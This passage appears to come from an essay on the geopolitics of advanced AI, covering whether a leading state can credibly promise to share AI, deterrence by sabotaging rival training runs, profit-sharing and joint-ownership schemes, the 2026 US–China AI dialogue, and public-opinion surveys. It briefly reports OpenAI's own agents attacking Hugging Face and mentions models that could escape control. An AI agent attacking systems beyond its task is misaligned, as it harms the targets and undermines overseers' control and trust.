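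Fearon himself is less worried about a war between great powers. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, he argues that advanced AI would not let anyone conquer a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, without having rehearsed the whole operation. If the state had 200 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all.

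His argument suggests that 10 percent is far too low for a country like China. But it applies best to invasion, and it reassures only governments that have nuclear weapons and accept the argument. Mueller points out that leaders act on their beliefs, so one who wrongly thinks his missiles will soon be useless has the same motive to attack as one who is right.

Governments that feel threatened do not always attack. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Mueller thinks China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first, because China could then copy it and perhaps use it better.

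### Whether a rival would believe the promise to share

The leader has a good reason to offer to share AI. Suppose war also takes 20 points from the leader. It then ends up with 30 if it is attacked, 65 if it shares, and 90 if it keeps its AI to itself and is not attacked. It therefore prefers sharing to war, but it would do better to stop sharing once the danger of an attack has passed, and the rival can foresee this.

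| What the rival expects | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader will not share | 30 | 10 | Attack |
| The leader will share with 60% probability | 30 | 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 10 = 25 | Attack |
| The leader will share with 90% probability | 30 | 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 10 = 32.5 | Wait |
| The leader will certainly share | 30 | 35 | Wait |

With these numbers, the rival must be more than 80 percent sure that the leader will keep its word. Few states have that much confidence in an adversary, particularly about what its next government will do.

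Dustin Tingley tested this logic in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Volunteers in a laboratory repeatedly divided money while their bargaining strength changed. When they were more likely to play another round, they wasted more of the money on conflict, because they had more to fear from becoming weak. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor substitute for governments, but the result suggests that expecting a long relationship does not by itself create trust.

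A leader can reassure rivals more convincingly if it shares things it cannot take back. A rival that has copied a model's weights, trained its own engineers and installed the chips on its own territory will keep much of its strength even if the leader changes its mind. The leader can still cut off access to a model on its own servers, which is why some European lawmakers complained of an American "kill switch" after the June order on Fable 5. But sharing that cannot be reversed is also the most dangerous kind if the model can help terrorists or escape control.

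Mueller recommends agreements that give both sides little to gain by cheating, with rewards that continue over time and depend on good behaviour. He also discusses having the leader reassure rivals by deliberately leaving its AI facilities open to attack, so that they can punish it if it misbehaves. That would be hard to arrange in the United States, where private companies own most of the facilities and many have backups. Leaving the facilities exposed would also conflict with protecting them from everyone else.

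### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals who don't believe a leader's promises might still restrain it with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argue that a great power would feel endangered by a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival controlled it. They expect states to deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, whether by secretly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme, by destroying the data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

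Sabotage is a credible threat because it can do the saboteur much less harm than war. Suppose a covert attack would set the rival in the earlier example back 5 points and had a 70 percent chance of keeping its later odds at 50 percent instead of 10. The attack would be worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 − 5 = 33 points to the rival, slightly more than a war. But the rival would then have a reason to carry out the threat, and the leader might retaliate.

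A state also has to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the MAIM proposal greatly understates how hard it would be for countries to observe one another's progress. Suppose 5 out of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and an intelligence service flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 14 projects on average, about two-thirds of them harmless. Sabotaging all 14 could convince the other country that it was already under attack.

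Retaliation in kind may not deter sabotage either. Mueller, who cites Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, writes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice a valuable asset of its own to destroy a more valuable one of the leader's. If both countries' best data centres were destroyed, the trailing country would have lost less. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than damage to the rival's AI industry, and the rival might doubt that the leader would risk a wider war.

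*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence, because it would slow both sides and so reduce the pressure to race. But deterrence would probably only delay the most advanced AI, and it could become unstable if companies made their systems so resistant to hacking and sabotage that a missile strike was the only threat left. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* rejects the proposal more firmly.

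Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the task is to make those threats stabilising. This is a fair answer to critics who only find the idea unpleasant, but it is less convincing if stabilising the threats requires information that states do not have.

Other strategists want governments to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, without trying to win the race or slow it. A country that expects to survive losing the race has less reason to attack the winner. In the worked example, strong defences might keep the rival's later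 chance at 35 percent without the leader's help.

Deterrence by sabotage also works poorly when AI is widely distributed, because a government can credibly threaten one enormous data centre but not thousands of smaller ones in forty countries. But if training a dangerous system still required an enormous data centre, states could share older models widely and keep watching the few sites where someone might build a stronger one.

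### Sharing income, ownership or control

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year. A company that made a profit of 5 percent of that, or $6 trillion, would pay about $970 billion, roughly $120 for each person in the world.

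This promise costs a company little while such profits are still unlikely, and the money would matter a lot to poor people. But it would hardly reassure a rival government. China's share would be about $165 billion, less than 1 percent of its economy, and would not restore its military position. Payments worth 25 points on the earlier scale would prevent the attack as effectively as shared technology, but the rival could not force the leader to keep paying.

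In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop advanced AI while people and institutions around the world buy their shares. His plan includes government safety rules, stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. He considers it imperfect but more practical than creating a new international laboratory, especially if little time remains. Investors in Shanghai or Lagos would profit from the leading company's success, and a government that bombed the company's data centres would destroy its own citizens' savings.

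Shares give their owners more than a promise of charity would, because they carry legal rights and sometimes votes. But the company's home government can override those rights. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. Many people think the freeze was right, but Chinese officials would remember it before relying on shares in an American AI company. People without savings would also get nothing unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

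In a joint international project, several states would build and control the system together. Each could keep its own engineers on site to see how the system was trained, and the project could require several governments to approve any major use. The International Space Station shows how mutual dependence can hold partners together. Russian equipment helps keep it in orbit and American equipment supplies much of its power, and the two countries kept running it together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

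But rivals have to trust each other enough to begin. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, but would give up its own bombs only after inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Each side was asking the other to be vulnerable first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

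A smaller project among friendly countries might be possible sooner. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, started with an American majority and gave other members more influence as it grew. Mueller suggests that even an AI project without China might reassure Chinese leaders a little, if they expected America's allies to restrain it. Chinese leaders could also see the project as an alliance against them.

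Countries would find it easier to share AI if they could share only civilian uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that this is difficult because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks for military systems. Rivals could then see more easily whether shared AI had become part of a weapon.

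### How distribution could create new fears

A state that shares AI with one rival may frighten others. If the United States gave China enough to protect itself from American AI, Taiwan and India might feel less safe. They might ask for the same technology, and their neighbours might then ask too. Two countries with advanced AI form one pair, five form ten pairs, and ten form forty-five. Some of those countries will be friends, but each new pair adds another chance of a misunderstanding or a preventive attack.

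Shared technology can also help the recipient build what the donor fears. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Mueller expects a similar trade-off with AI, where sharing technology may calm a rival but will also tend to make it more able to attack.

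In his chapter, Fearon says he thinks the greater danger is that AI will help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, which nuclear deterrence does little to prevent. Governments might then agree to share AI among themselves but keep it from everybody else. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated similarly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and many countries without them still resent the arrangement.

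Distribution could also make countries race faster. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed that states have less room for caution when they are closer together in the race. Two contributors to the collection disagree about how dangerous speed is. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, so a faster and more open race might make the world more stable. Miles Brundage thinks fierce competition already leads companies to neglect safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Openness about what systems can do would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps without requiring a faster race, provided it did not also reveal how to build them.

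Amodei estimates that Chinese models are only about six to twelve months behind American ones, so the ordinary spread of the technology may give rivals some reassurance. A government that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to start a war over the gap. It would have more reason if it thought automated research was about to make the gap permanent.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss the risks of AI, but neither has agreed to share advanced systems. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House then said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue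 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but said the countries' interests would not always coincide.

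Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed "globalist regulation". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the meeting was friendly but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. The United States extended its chip controls the same day.

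After the trip, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

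The channel could still prevent an accident from becoming a war. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack, but only after learning whose agents they were. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so even with a perfect telephone line, no one could have truthfully explained the attack during that week. The channel would be more useful if companies detected their own agents' attacks faster.

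A hotline also does little about the commitment problem. Chinese officials may fully understand American AI and still fear what a later president will do with it. Exchanging testing methods would not change China's odds in a future conflict. The dialogue could lead to stronger measures, such as letting each side inspect the other's largest data centres, but neither government has publicly promised that.

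### What the public fears

The best-known poll in support of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence came from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Statement. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of these, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation.

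For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, too small to explain such a lopsided result. But the 64 percent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI after convincing safety tests and people who would never accept it, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban. The institute also campaigns for a ban, so independent surveys are valuable.

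Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent preferred faster development. This supports the institute's finding that most people want caution, although rules for present-day AI are much milder than a ban.

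Americans' trust in both companies and the government to handle AI is low. In *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. A majority wanted more control over how AI affects their lives. People with these views could reasonably oppose leaving AI to a few companies and still distrust the officials who would enforce a ban.

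People outside the United States and China also doubt both countries. In Pew's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. A treaty that these two powers ran alone would start with little public confidence.

Fewer surveys cover concentrated control directly. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers related questions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Seventy-three percent were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people, and the same share were as concerned about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful weapons. Researchers are not representative of the public, but their answers suggest that wide distribution might ease the first fear while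 increasing the second.

All of these surveys predate the Hugging Face attack, so opinion may have changed since. They also mainly cover trust and rules, and no published study appears to have tested whether wide distribution itself makes people feel less threatened. Researchers could test this by describing the same powerful AI system to three randomly chosen groups, telling one that a single company controls it, another that many countries own it jointly, and the third that anyone can download it. They could then compare how threatened each group felt, ideally in both the United States and China. A similar experiment with military planners would be more informative about war, but much harder to arrange.

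In *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 percent of people surveyed in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But they were predicting their own feelings, and their answer could apply equally to a ban, a licensing system or rules for widely shared AI.

### Feeling safer and being safer

People can feel in control without having much control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' test scores with the help of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were much more willing to use it if they could adjust its predictions slightly. Whether they could change a prediction by 2, 5 or 10 points made little difference. A company could perhaps reassure its users similarly, by letting them choose an AI agent's personality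 and daily tasks while executives kept every important decision.

Owning something for protection can also make people feel safer than they are. About eight in ten American gun owners told Pew in 2023 that owning a gun made them feel safer. But David Studdert and colleagues found in 2022 that Californians who lived with a handgun owner died by homicide at more than twice the rate of neighbours in gun-free homes. The study could not completely rule out other differences between the households, and AI is unlike a gun in many ways. Still, the finding is a reason to measure how distributing AI affects people's safety as well as how safe they say they feel.

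False reassurance has different consequences for the public and for states. Citizens who feel safe may stop demanding inspections, which could leave an AI company or a government with fewer checks. A rival state that feels safe may decide not to attack, so its belief can prevent a war even if it is mistaken. But if the leader has secretly kept a much stronger system for itself, the rival will discover the mistake only when it is too weak to resist. Governments know this, so they are likely to want inspectors, weights or chips of their own before they believe that anyone has really shared AI with them.
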